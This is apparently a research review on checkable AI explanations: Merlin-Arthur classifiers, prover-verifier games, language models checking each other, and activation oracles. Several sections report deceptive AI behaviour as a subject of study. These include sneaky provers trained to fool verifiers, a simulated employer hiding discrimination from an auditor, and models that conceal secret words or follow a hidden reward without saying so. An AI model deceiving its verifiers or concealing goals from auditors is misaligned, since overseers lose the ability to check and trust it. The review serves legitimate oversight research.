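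Another experiment used the digits 1 to 5 to compare results with and without Morgana. Without her, Merlin and Arthur kept their error rate low even when the selected pixels contained little information about the digit, so Merlin must have signaled the answer through his choice of pixels. With Morgana, this signaling disappeared, and the error rate rose when Merlin could pass on only a few pixels. The rise is a good sign, because a few pixels often don't contain enough evidence to identify a digit.

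These completeness figures can differ from the accuracy a user would get, because in some versions Merlin needs to know the correct class. In those versions, Merlin is a program that searches each image for the pixels that best lead Arthur to that class.

The researchers also simulated an employer who wants to hire only men and to hide this from an auditor. Merlin could pass on only one column of each person's census record, and training penalised it for choosing the column for sex. When soundness didn't matter, Merlin passed on education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur learned to tell the sexes apart by which column it received. An auditor with their own Morgana could have exposed this by passing on working hours for men and education for women.

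The researchers then required a soundness of at least 90 percent. With a moderate penalty, Merlin openly showed Arthur the sex column. With a heavy penalty, it hid the column, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45 percent, so the discrimination no longer worked. By contrast, when the researchers trained ordinary networks to hide the same column from six common explanation methods, the networks still predicted sex with over 98 percent accuracy, and the methods barely highlighted the column.

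This success depended on leaving out the columns for relationship and marital status. With those included, Merlin could hide the sex column and still reach 71 percent completeness, mostly by sending the relationship column instead. Morgana can't prevent this, because that column really is informative about a person's sex. The auditor would at least see which column Merlin used, but would have to decide whether using it counts as discrimination.

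### From pixels to concepts

Sets of pixels are hard to search and often hard to interpret, so *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) has Merlin and Morgana choose from a list of concepts instead. For photographs, it uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to score how well each picture matches each of 10,000 common words and short phrases. Merlin and Morgana each pass 32 of these scores to Arthur, a small network that receives nothing else. The deployed system leaves out Morgana. Merlin doesn't receive the class, so completeness is ordinary accuracy.

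They tested the system on ImageNet and two other sets of photographs. CIFAR-100 has small pictures in 100 classes, and COCOLogic defines its classes by logical rules about what a picture contains. The two CLEVR-Hans sets contain computer-generated scenes of simple objects. For these scenes, another program described the objects, and the selectors passed along 12 of 64 features. The table compares the system with an ordinary image classifier and with a Merlin-Arthur classifier that works on pixels. All figures are percentages.

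| Dataset | Ordinary classifier: accuracy | Pixels: completeness / soundness | Concepts: completeness / soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5 | 15.3 / 96.3 | 83.3 / 99.99 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 35.1 / 99.7 | 67.0 / 99.9 |
| COCOLogic | 65.8 | 42.6 / 97.7 | 75.4 / 97.9 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 97.9 | 96.6 / 99.99 | 98.9 / 100 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 98.7 | 97.6 / 99.9 | 97.9 / 100 |

Using concepts made the game workable on real photographs, where the pixel version was sound but usually failed to name the right class. The comparison is rather unfair to the pixel version, which could send only 32 of 1,024 pixels on CIFAR-100, while every CLIP score summarises a whole picture. The ordinary classifier also lacked CLIP's training on captions.

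A fairer baseline for measuring the effect of the selection is the system's own Arthur before the game began, when Arthur could use all 10,000 scores. Accuracy was then 86.0 percent on CIFAR-100, 77.1 percent on ImageNet and 81.4 percent on COCOLogic. Limiting Arthur to Merlin's 32 scores therefore lowered accuracy by about 3 to 10 points.

When Turan and colleagues trained Arthur without Morgana, completeness stayed about the same, but soundness fell sharply, to 37.9 percent on CIFAR-100 and 10.4 percent on ImageNet.

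The concepts are easier to read than scattered pixels, though not always easy to understand. For cowboy hats, the five Merlin selected most often were "fedora", "cowgirl", "rodeo", "southwestern" and "boots". For candles, they were "candle", "candles", "advent", "yen" and "cover". Turan and colleagues chose these classes as illustrations and say the concepts are more meaningful for some classes than for others.

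The game also doesn't remove false patterns that are present throughout the training data. If polar bears are the only animals photographed in snow, Morgana cannot find snow in a picture of anything else, so Arthur can safely accept snow as evidence. Turan and colleagues tested this with CLEVR-Hans scenes in which, for example, grey cubes always went with one class during training but not in the final test. On CLEVR-Hans3, their system's accuracy fell from 99.4 percent on scenes with the false pattern to 94.2 percent on scenes without it, where an ordinary network using the same concepts reached 95.0 percent. When 1 percent of the training scenes lacked the pattern, the system reached 97.1 percent and the ordinary network 94.8. Morgana needs some counterexamples in the training data, but seems to make good use of even a few.

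### What remains unproved for the concept version

The high soundness figures in the table were measured against one trained Morgana. There are about $10^{92}$ ways to choose 32 concepts from 10,000, and a stronger search might find misleading selections that this Morgana missed. Turan and colleagues gave Merlin and Morgana the same architecture, which makes it plausible that the two are equally capable, but did not estimate $\alpha$ or $\kappa$. They describe the theory as motivation for their system and do not calculate a guarantee for any dataset.

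The theorem is also awkward to apply to CLIP scores. A feature in this system is a concept together with its exact score, and two photographs will almost never share 32 exact scores, so nobody can estimate precision by counting. The scores may also act like a fingerprint of the photograph, so that Arthur could recognise the class from the pattern of numbers even where the words attached to them explain little. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns how much information the features carry, and such a pattern carries a lot.

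### Inputs that someone has altered

Morgana can choose which parts of a genuine input Arthur receives, but it can't change them. Wäldchen and colleagues compare soundness with resistance to adversarial examples, since neither hiding part of an object nor slightly changing its pixels should turn it into another object. The comparison is intuitively reasonable, but a classifier can be sound and still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, because an attacker who changes pixels can create features that no selection from the original photograph would contain.

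The theoretical guarantee depends on how closely the real inputs match the test data. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the true completeness and soundness errors are no larger than the measured ones plus two corrections. The first accounts for the limited size of the test set and is about 1.5 percentage points for 10,000 images at 95 percent confidence. The second is the largest difference between the probabilities that the test data and the real inputs assign to any set of images. If an attacker supplies all the inputs and none resembles the test data, this difference can reach 100 percentage points, and the bound then places no limit on the errors.

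In the concept version, the attacker can also act before the game starts, by doctoring the photograph. This may change the CLIP scores, and Merlin would then select from a list of incorrect scores.

The same problem can arise in text, as with the sentence "My car is dirty", which Chen and colleagues added to hotel reviews. If "dirty" is rare in genuine reviews of clean hotels, Morgana will seldom find it there, and Arthur can learn to treat it as strong evidence of a dirty hotel. An attacker can then mislead Arthur by adding the word to a review of a clean hotel, and Merlin may pass the word to Arthur.

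## A language model that writes checkable solutions for another model's answers

In a Merlin-Arthur classifier, the explainer can only pass on parts of the input. This helps little with an arithmetic question, because a checker needs the working, which the question doesn't contain. A language model can write out the working, but people may not be able to follow it.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, studied this problem at OpenAI using school mathematics. They first trained a language model only to get the final answer right. Its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible, even when the answers were correct. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. These solutions lacked *legibility*. A model's solutions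 are legible if people accept the correct ones and reject similar-looking wrong ones. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) also found that training only for correct answers lowered legibility slightly, by 2.1 points as rated by another language model.

### Writing for a weaker reader

To make solutions more legible, Kirchner and colleagues trained the model, which they call the prover, against a much smaller verifier that learns to score how likely a solution is to be correct. The prover's instructions assign it either a helpful or a sneaky role. It gets a reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, provided they are correct in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky role. In each round, they train a new verifier on solutions from all earlier rounds, then train the prover against it. The method requires problems with known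 answers.

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier, and its errors became subtler. In one late example, the only flaw was an equation that misrepresented a sentence in the problem. The helpful prover became more accurate, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more reliably. By the end, its solutions were as legible as before training and were correct much more often.

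The checkable solutions were still less accurate than those of the model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the accuracies as about 60 percent and 80 percent, respectively. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the *legibility tax*. The contractors also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as training went on, which suggests that the method improves deception as well as clarity. This result is tentative, because it comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed.

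Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and the provers were weak. When the two had equal power, the verifier stopped becoming more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very weak verifier can't check the solutions at all, and that a prover that resembles its verifier can predict the verifier's mistakes. But they can't rule out that poor settings caused these failures.

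Kirchner and colleagues also trained new sneaky provers to attack the finished verifiers. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood all the attacks after the first round, while verifiers with a thousandth remained vulnerable until the fifth. The researchers call their tests "far from complete", and they did not use the verifier's weights to search directly for an error.

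### A separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues' prover both solves problems and explains its solutions, so training it to write clearly also affects how it solves problems. They suggested having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution for readers. Kim and Lee built such a pair. They trained a *solver*, based on the language model Llama 2, only to get answers right, and then froze it. A *translator*, also based on Llama 2, receives the problem and the solver's rough working and writes a clean solution. The verifier is a smaller language model with 1.5 billion weights.

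The translator also plays two roles. The *faithful translator* has to keep the solver's final answer, whether or not it is right. "Faithful" means only that the final answers match. The *sneaky translator* has to argue for a wrong answer, and it receives the correct answer so that it can avoid it.

For each problem and role, the translator writes four versions. Let $v'$ be the number of standard deviations by which the verifier's score for a version exceeds the average of the four. The rewards are as follows:

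| Version | Reward |
|---|---|
| Final answer doesn't fit the role | −2 |
| Answer fits the role, score at or below average | −2 |
| Sneaky, above average | $v'$ |
| Faithful, above average, solver was right | $v'$ |
| Faithful, above average, solver was wrong | $-v'$ |

The last row is meant to discourage the faithful translator from making the solver's errors convincing, but it does so only weakly. Among four versions, $v'$ can't exceed about 1.7, so the penalty for even the most convincing defence of a wrong answer is smaller than the 2-point penalty for a below-average one. The translator does best by scoring just above average, so the reward doesn't encourage it to make a wrong answer look wrong.

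Kim and Lee analyse an idealised form of this game in which the verifier chooses its strategy first and each translator then chooses its best response. They prove that the game is in equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound, meaning it gives full marks to every correct translation and none to any wrong solution.

At equilibrium the verifier is sound, meaning that no wrong solution scores above zero. A perfect verifier would make no errors, so a verifier that chooses its best strategy makes none at equilibrium either. If a wrong solution did score above zero, the sneaky translator would switch to it and the verifier would make an error, which is a contradiction.

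The proof assumes a perfect verifier, and a small network may not be able to become one. "Correct" also refers only to the final answer, so a verifier that solved every problem itself, paired with a translator that wrote only the answer, would satisfy the theorem. The translator needs to show its working only because real verifiers are too weak to check answers without it. The theorem doesn't account for that weakness, so it doesn't show that the solutions contain valid arguments.

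On 1,024 test problems, the accuracies were:

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained as in Kirchner and colleagues' game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so the legibility tax almost disappeared. This was an easy test, though, because the translator was given the solver's answer and told to end with it. The comparison with the single prover is also uncertain. Kim and Lee changed several details of the original method, and they acknowledge that their single prover may have done badly because it had no chance to reason before writing its solution.

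It is less clear whether the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but did not test them on people. They report the verifier's average scores, but not how often it accepted right and wrong answers. A user would need those rates because the solver is wrong 43 percent of the time, and the faithful translator then writes a tidy solution for the wrong answer.

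### One problem through the system

Kim and Lee show what each model wrote for one problem. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. Before training, the solver stopped at today's number and answered 126. After training, it calculated 3 × 42 = 126, added 42 and gave the correct answer, 168.

The untrained faithful translator turned this into five wordy steps, including the addition. After eight rounds of training, it wrote only two steps: yesterday's number was 42, and today's was 3 × 42 = 126. The next line gives the answer as 168. Kim and Lee say this version gets straight to the point, but it leaves out the addition that produces the answer.

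At first, the sneaky translator wrote a clumsy solution that reached 168 halfway through, added 42 again to get 210, and ended with a claim that the verifier would be convinced. After eight rounds, it wrote the same two steps as the faithful translator and gave the answer as 126.

The two final solutions therefore contain the same working and differ only in the answer. If anything, the wrong one reads better, because its answer follows from its last line. To tell them apart, the verifier has to recognize that the answer should be a total and do the addition itself. That is easy here, but on a harder problem the verifier might not be able to do the missing step.

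This is only one example, and Kim and Lee don't report how often steps are missing. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the general risk that reasoning can look coherent from line to line but skip a step that only a strong model can fill in. It also warns that many measures of legibility use strong models or people as judges, and these judges may fill in the missing step without noticing.

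### A valid argument or a true account

If the translator had included the addition, the solution would be a valid argument for 168, and anyone could check it without knowing anything about the solver. That would be good evidence that the prediction is correct, but it wouldn't show how the solver reached 168. The solver might have multiplied 42 by 4, or drawn on a similar problem from its training data, and the solution would be just as valid.

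The translator's instructions are to use the same reasoning as the solver, but its reward depends only on the final answer and the verifier's score. Replacing the solver's reasoning with a more convincing argument would not lower that reward. Even an exact copy of the solver's working might not be a faithful rationale, because a language model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its answer.

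Kirchner and colleagues make the same distinction between legibility and explaining how a model reasoned, and argue that correctness matters more when the stakes are high. That is reasonable for a sum, where a valid argument shows that the answer is correct. It is less convincing for a parole or loan decision, where someone may need to know whether the predictor relied on a person's race even if the written argument is sound.

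### When the verifier knows too little

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tested whether existing language models can check each other without special training. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five separate claims. The verifier can accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the claim it rates most suspicious. The prover then defends the claim or changes its answer, and the exchange can last up to 12 rounds. The system marks an answer as trusted only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

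Zhang, Foster and Sedoc used questions from GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The questions from Humanity's Last Exam are harder and cover many more fields. The table uses figures from the original study and from the same researchers' later paper, *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026).

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Trusted answers | Correct among trusted | Correct among the rest |
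|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 108 of 198 | 93.5% | 51.1% |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 85 of 198 | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 112 of 198 | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 158 of 513 | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 268 of 513 | 59.0% | 31.0% |

For the first two pairs, the verifier's acceptance was a useful sign that an answer was right. The size of the effect for Sonnet and Haiku is uncertain, because the original study reported different figures: it trusted 77 percent of answers, and 84.2 percent of those were correct. The reason for the difference is unclear. Flash-Lite's acceptance was a much weaker sign, because the answers it didn't accept were right nearly as often.

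On the harder questions, the trusted answers, which Haiku had accepted, were less accurate than the others, although the difference could be due to chance. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku could challenge only claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't judge. A verifier that doesn't know the subject can catch a contradiction or a wrong sign in a derivation, but not a confident false statement about a fact it has never learned. The stronger pair did much better overall, but on the 25 engineering questions its trusted answers were 24 points less accurate than the rest.

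Sedoc and colleagues see this collapse as a warning sign that users can notice without knowing the correct answers. But users need the correct answers to see that trusted answers are no better than the rest, as the later paper acknowledges. With a new set of hard questions, they would see only that Haiku had accepted the answers to about a third of them.

A simpler method also did well on GPQA. When Sonnet answered each question eight times, 72 percent of the questions got the same answer every time, and 91.5 percent of those answers were correct. The two methods caught partly different errors. In a version where the verifier had to issue at least one challenge, 96.3 percent of the answers that passed both tests were correct.

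The original study assumed an honest prover. In the later one, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc gave Sonnet the correct answers and told it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 6.1 percent of these defences, and 9.1 percent when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model. Haiku had accepted 7 of Sonnet's 47 honest mistakes, or 14.9 percent. These rates don't show that deliberate errors are easier to catch, because Sonnet had to defend a wrong answer to every question, including easy ones where Haiku could probably recognise the right answer, while its honest mistakes would mostly have been on hard questions. Kirchner and colleagues also trained their sneaky provers to deceive the verifier, but Sonnet had no such training.

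### A fixed verifier that no prover can fool

All of these verifiers are neural networks, so their soundness has to be established by testing. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) instead use a short human-written program as the verifier, and train only the model that has to produce proofs the program accepts. Their example is finding the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers.

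For 168 and 126, the answer is 42. The model also supplies two numbers as a proof, here 1 and −1, because

$$1 \times 168 + (-1) \times 126 = 42$$

The program checks that 42 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 168 and 126 also divides the left side of the equation, and therefore divides 42, so no common divisor can be larger than 42. If a dishonest model answers 21, the program will reject the answer however capable the model is. Although 21 divides both numbers, every sum of multiples of 168 and 126 is a multiple of 42, so no proof of this kind exists for 21.

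In general, a verifier $V$ of this type satisfies

$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts } y \text{ from } P] \le s \quad \text{for every prover } P \text{ and every wrong answer } y$$

to every question. For common divisors, $s$ is 0. The guarantee covers provers with unlimited computing power that know the program's code. Kirchner and colleagues, by contrast, aimed for soundness only against provers of the same type as the helpful one, and could test it only against the few they trained.

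Amit and colleagues trained a small network on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. It gave the right answer for 98.6 percent of test pairs and proved its answer for 96.0 percent. An identical network that didn't have to give proofs was right 99.8 percent of the time, so requiring proofs lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. When a proof fails, the user discards the answer, even though it may be right, and so never accepts a wrong one.

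The network did best when trained to write some steps of Euclid's algorithm, the usual method for finding common divisors, before its proof. It also proved answers for pairs that needed more steps than it wrote. Those proofs are just as valid, but the written steps can't be a full account of how the network found them.

A fixed verifier requires an exact definition of a correct answer. In theory, such a verifier exists for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, though the prover may need an impractical amount of computing power. For a narrower class of problems, the honest prover can work efficiently. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies such proofs for AI safety, along with a weaker kind whose guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing time. The fixed verifier can also be a program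 that checks mathematical proofs line by line, if they are written in a formal language such as Lean.

Classifying film reviews or photographs of birds doesn't qualify, because nobody has defined a correct classification precisely enough for a program to check it. The library problem qualifies only in part, because a program can confirm that 42 + 126 = 168 but not that this is the sum the question asks for. The sneaky prover exploited this step from words to mathematics when it wrote its misleading equation. Amit and colleagues also had to train a separate model for each task, and they leave a single model that can satisfy many verifiers to future work.

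### Checkers who make mistakes

A program carries out every check correctly, but a person may misread a number or lose concentration. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc worked out what can still be guaranteed when the verifier is human. In their protocol, the person accepts a claim only after a set amount of evidence and rejects it at the first failed check. After $n$ checks, the chances of acceptance satisfy

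$$\text{false claim} \le \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 - c_i(1-q)\big), \qquad \text{true claim} \ge \prod_{i=1}^{n} a_i c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the chance that the person carries out check $i$ correctly, and $a_i$ is the chance that an honest model supplies what the check needs. The highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check is $q$. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to be accepted, but it also gives a true claim another chance to fail. In one example with very reliable checkers, any review of 2 to 11 checks keeps false acceptances below 10 percent and false rejections below 20 percent.

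Other tasks have no suitable length. Suppose a language model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks randomly chosen requirements, such as whether a speaker's two sessions overlap. If only one of 100 requirements is violated, each check has a 1 percent chance of testing it. If the organiser carries out 90 percent of checks correctly, the schedule must pass more than 300 checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad schedule down to 5 percent, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a good one is then practically zero.

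Random selection causes part of the problem. Going through the whole list twice would take 200 checks and miss a conflict at most 1 percent of the time. But the guaranteed chance of a good schedule passing 200 checks by someone who gets one in ten wrong would still be almost zero. The protocol doesn't allow a second look at an apparent conflict before the schedule is rejected, as a real organiser would take.

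Splitting a task into small checks can help when each check is much easier than the whole task. A person can check the product of two large tables of numbers by repeating the multiplication or by running a quick randomised test that catches a wrong product at least half the time. In Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's example, five quick tests limit the risk of accepting a wrong product to 3.3 percent, while repeating the multiplication with the same total effort gives a risk of 6.2 percent. These figures depend on assumptions about how often people make mistakes in each task, and no people took part in the study. If repeating the multiplication were half as demanding as assumed, its risk would fall to 3.4 percent, almost the same as for the quick tests.

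## Language models that describe another model's internal activations

Kim and Lee's translator reads the solver's written working, which can leave out what determined the answer. An explainer might do better if it read the predictor's activations instead. In a language model, these are long lists of numbers, one list for each *token* (a word or piece of a word) at each layer. Researchers now feed these lists to a second language model, the verbalizer, which describes them in words. The verbalizer's rationale is a claim about the predictor's internal state, and a person who has only the input and the answer may be unable to check it.

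### Asking questions about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers to answer questions about activations in plain English. In their main example, the predictor has learned to give hints about a secret word, "tree", without using it. They run the predictor on a prompt, copy its activations from one layer, and insert them into the prompt of a second model, the *activation oracle*, along with a question about the secret word.

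The oracle is a copy of the predictor with a small set of extra trained weights. Its prompt contains a placeholder for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, a program changes the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at each placeholder to

$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\, \frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

where $v_i$ is the predictor's activation and the double bars stand for length. The oracle therefore receives the direction of $v_i$, scaled to the size of its own activations.

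Training used about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting up to 20 tokens just before or after the activations. The researchers knew the right answers because they had the texts, but they had no such answers for what a model conceals. The oracle therefore has to generalise from facts about texts to facts about another model's hidden knowledge.

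On 20 models with secret words, the oracle named the word in 21 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. In another test, where the predictor follows coded instructions without revealing them, the oracle was right 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent. Karvonen and colleagues also gave the oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after further training on, for example, risky financial advice. An auditing program that used the oracle's answers scored an average of 2 out of 5, which is the score for naming the right subject. An existing method did equally well but needed tuning for each task.

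### Does the answer come from the activations?

A verbalizer can answer correctly without learning anything from the activations that the input text would not have revealed. Suppose the predictor reads a sentence about the United States, and someone asks the verbalizer for the country's currency. The verbalizer may find "dollar" in the activations, or it may find only "United States" and supply "dollar" from its own knowledge.

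In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call information *privileged* if it can be obtained from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They tested two verbalizers on six kinds of question like the one about currency. LIT, the method that activation oracles extend, trains the verbalizer on questions about activations. Patchscopes uses a copy of the predictor without further training. For comparison, the same language model answered from the input text alone. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

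| Model | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Some individual results differ from the averages. With Llama, for example, LIT was better at naming an athlete's sport, scoring 0.84 against 0.76. But a model clearly doesn't need access to the activations to score well on these questions.

Li and colleagues then trained another model to recover the input text from the activations, and had an ordinary Llama model answer the questions from the recovered text. Given all the activations from one layer, this two-step method did about as well as LIT on most kinds of question. The verbalizers may not work this way, but these tests can't distinguish a verbalizer that interprets the predictor's state from one that recovers the input text and answers from its own knowledge.

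To separate the two, they trained predictors on facts about invented people. In the first version, the facts fitted the names, so each person's country was one the name would suggest. LIT named the right country 72 percent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, LIT's accuracy fell to 3 percent, and its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the predictor had learned. In a third version, the countries, foods and games were also invented, and both verbalizers scored zero on every question.

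Another experiment trained only the verbalizer on the invented facts. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, because the predictor had not learned them. LIT scored between 12 and 45 percent, depending on the question. Some of this may be guesswork, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but only the verbalizer had learned what those answers were.

All these models were small, and the verbalizers had narrow training. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with shuffled facts on their more broadly trained oracles, which had never learned the facts. For three open models, untrained copies were about 5 percent accurate and trained oracles about 14 percent. The oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. The oracles therefore recovered some privileged information but missed most of it, since the predictors answered over 80 percent of such questions correctly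 when asked directly.

### Confidence and blind spots

An oracle that is right only some of the time would be more useful if users could tell which answers to trust. Karvonen and colleagues had not trained theirs to express doubt, and it often guessed. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of measuring confidence on the secret-word task, where their four oracles were right between 17 and 65 percent of the time. Asking the oracle to rate its own confidence as a number was useless. In one pair of examples where the secret word was "blue", the oracle gave 100 percent confidence to both its right answer and its wrong one.

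Asking the same question 20 times worked much better. The most common answer came up in 75 percent of the samples in the first example and in 10 percent in the second. If the auditor can list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one works better still. With one oracle, this more than doubled accuracy. An auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal usually won't have such a list.

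Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) also used repeated sampling in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. Accuracy rose from 46.6 to 94.3 percent when they kept only answers on which at least 8 of 10 samples agreed, but only 19.4 percent of cases had such an answer.

Agreement between samples can't expose a mistake that the oracle makes every time. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found a mistake of this kind where one might expect an advantage. They trained oracles on the activations of models that were hiding a word, and then tested how well each oracle could name hidden words. For models that gave hints and had no other training mixed in, the results were:

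| The oracle's training | Hidden word named |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

A simple classifier could still recover the word from the oracle's own activations, so the oracle failed when turning those activations into an answer. Perhaps the oracle learns to ignore a word that is present in every training example, because that word never helps it choose between answers. The differences were smaller for models that refused to give hints, and all the oracles did worse on those models. An auditor who trains an oracle on the suspect model may make the oracle worse at finding what that model hides.

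Better training data reduces some of these problems. Bauer and colleagues had a language model split a predictor's written reasoning into two parts and write a question about the second. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the predictor's activations on that part. Together with other changes, this raised the oracle's score on a new set of tests from 0.24 to 0.44, after adjusting for chance. The improved oracles gave more specific answers but still often invented details.

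### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Activation oracles need training questions with known answers. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that avoids this need by testing each description on a third model (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The method uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after converting it to a restricted form, in this case English text.

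The verbalizer is a copy of the predictor. It receives a single activation $h$ in place of a word in a fixed prompt, and writes a description $z$ of four or five short passages. The *reconstructor* is another copy, cut off at the layer that $h$ came from. It reads only the description and computes an estimate of the activation, $R(z)$. Training lowers the reconstruction loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_h\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)} \big[\, \|h - R(z)\|^2 \,\big]$$

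where $V(h)$ stands for the verbalizer's possible descriptions of $h$. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer can't, because its output is a sample of words, the same difficulty that Lei and colleagues had with masks. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones with the smaller errors more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

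$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\, \|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned $\bar h$ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. A score of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30 percent of what it would be if the reconstructor always returned $\bar h$.

The loss does not require descriptions to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers therefore first train both parts on summaries of the text before each activation. Claude Opus 4.5, another Anthropic model, wrote these summaries after being told to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. This initial training brings the variance explained to 0.3–0.4, and joint training then raises it to 0.6–0.8. A penalty discourages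 the verbalizer from drifting from ordinary English.

The descriptions also became more informative during training. The researchers ran five kinds of test where they knew what the activation should contain, and scores rose for all three Claude models they tried, though sometimes only a little. On a classification test with Claude Opus 4.6, the score rose from 83 to 86 percent.

### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

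To test whether a description relates to what the predictor does next, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the verbalizer's description mentioned a rabbit many times. It also quoted a sentence, absent from the prompt, about wearing a white jacket.

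The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and the edited text into two activations, and the difference between them gave a direction:

$$\Delta = R(z_{\mathrm{edited}}) - R(z_{\mathrm{original}})$$

They then added this direction to the predictor's own activation at the line break and let the predictor finish the couplet:

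$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\, \|h\|\, \frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the added vector is half as long as the activation. At that strength and above, "rabbit" no longer appeared, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". In one completion, the man's hunger was "like a ferocious mouse". The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as one about a mouse in a cat's house.

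Like the query-based claim checks in FAX, this test runs the predictor again and could have failed. It shows that the activation at the line break influences the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the verbalizer described the plan correctly, because $\Delta$ depends only on the two texts. If a person had written a description of a rabbit poem and then changed the animal, the reconstructor might have produced much the same direction. Adding a mouse-related direction to the activation could also simply make the word "mouse" more likely.

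A second experiment avoids the last problem. A user asks Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the model's instructions contain a formula that rewards even ones. The model almost always gives an even number and doesn't mention the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered as before. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit added no odd numbers to the text. They take this as evidence that the description captures the model's belief about its situation.

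*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) offers a more cautious reading. The added direction may act like an extra sentence in the prompt saying that even numbers bring a penalty. The activation would then influence the choice, but it might represent an instruction or a tendency towards certain outputs, and steering would have the same effect whichever it represented. The behaviour is also fragile, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

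### What auditors have found with it

The descriptions have been most convincing when they led to independent evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, and before the prompt mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. This led the researchers to suspect that the training data contained examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

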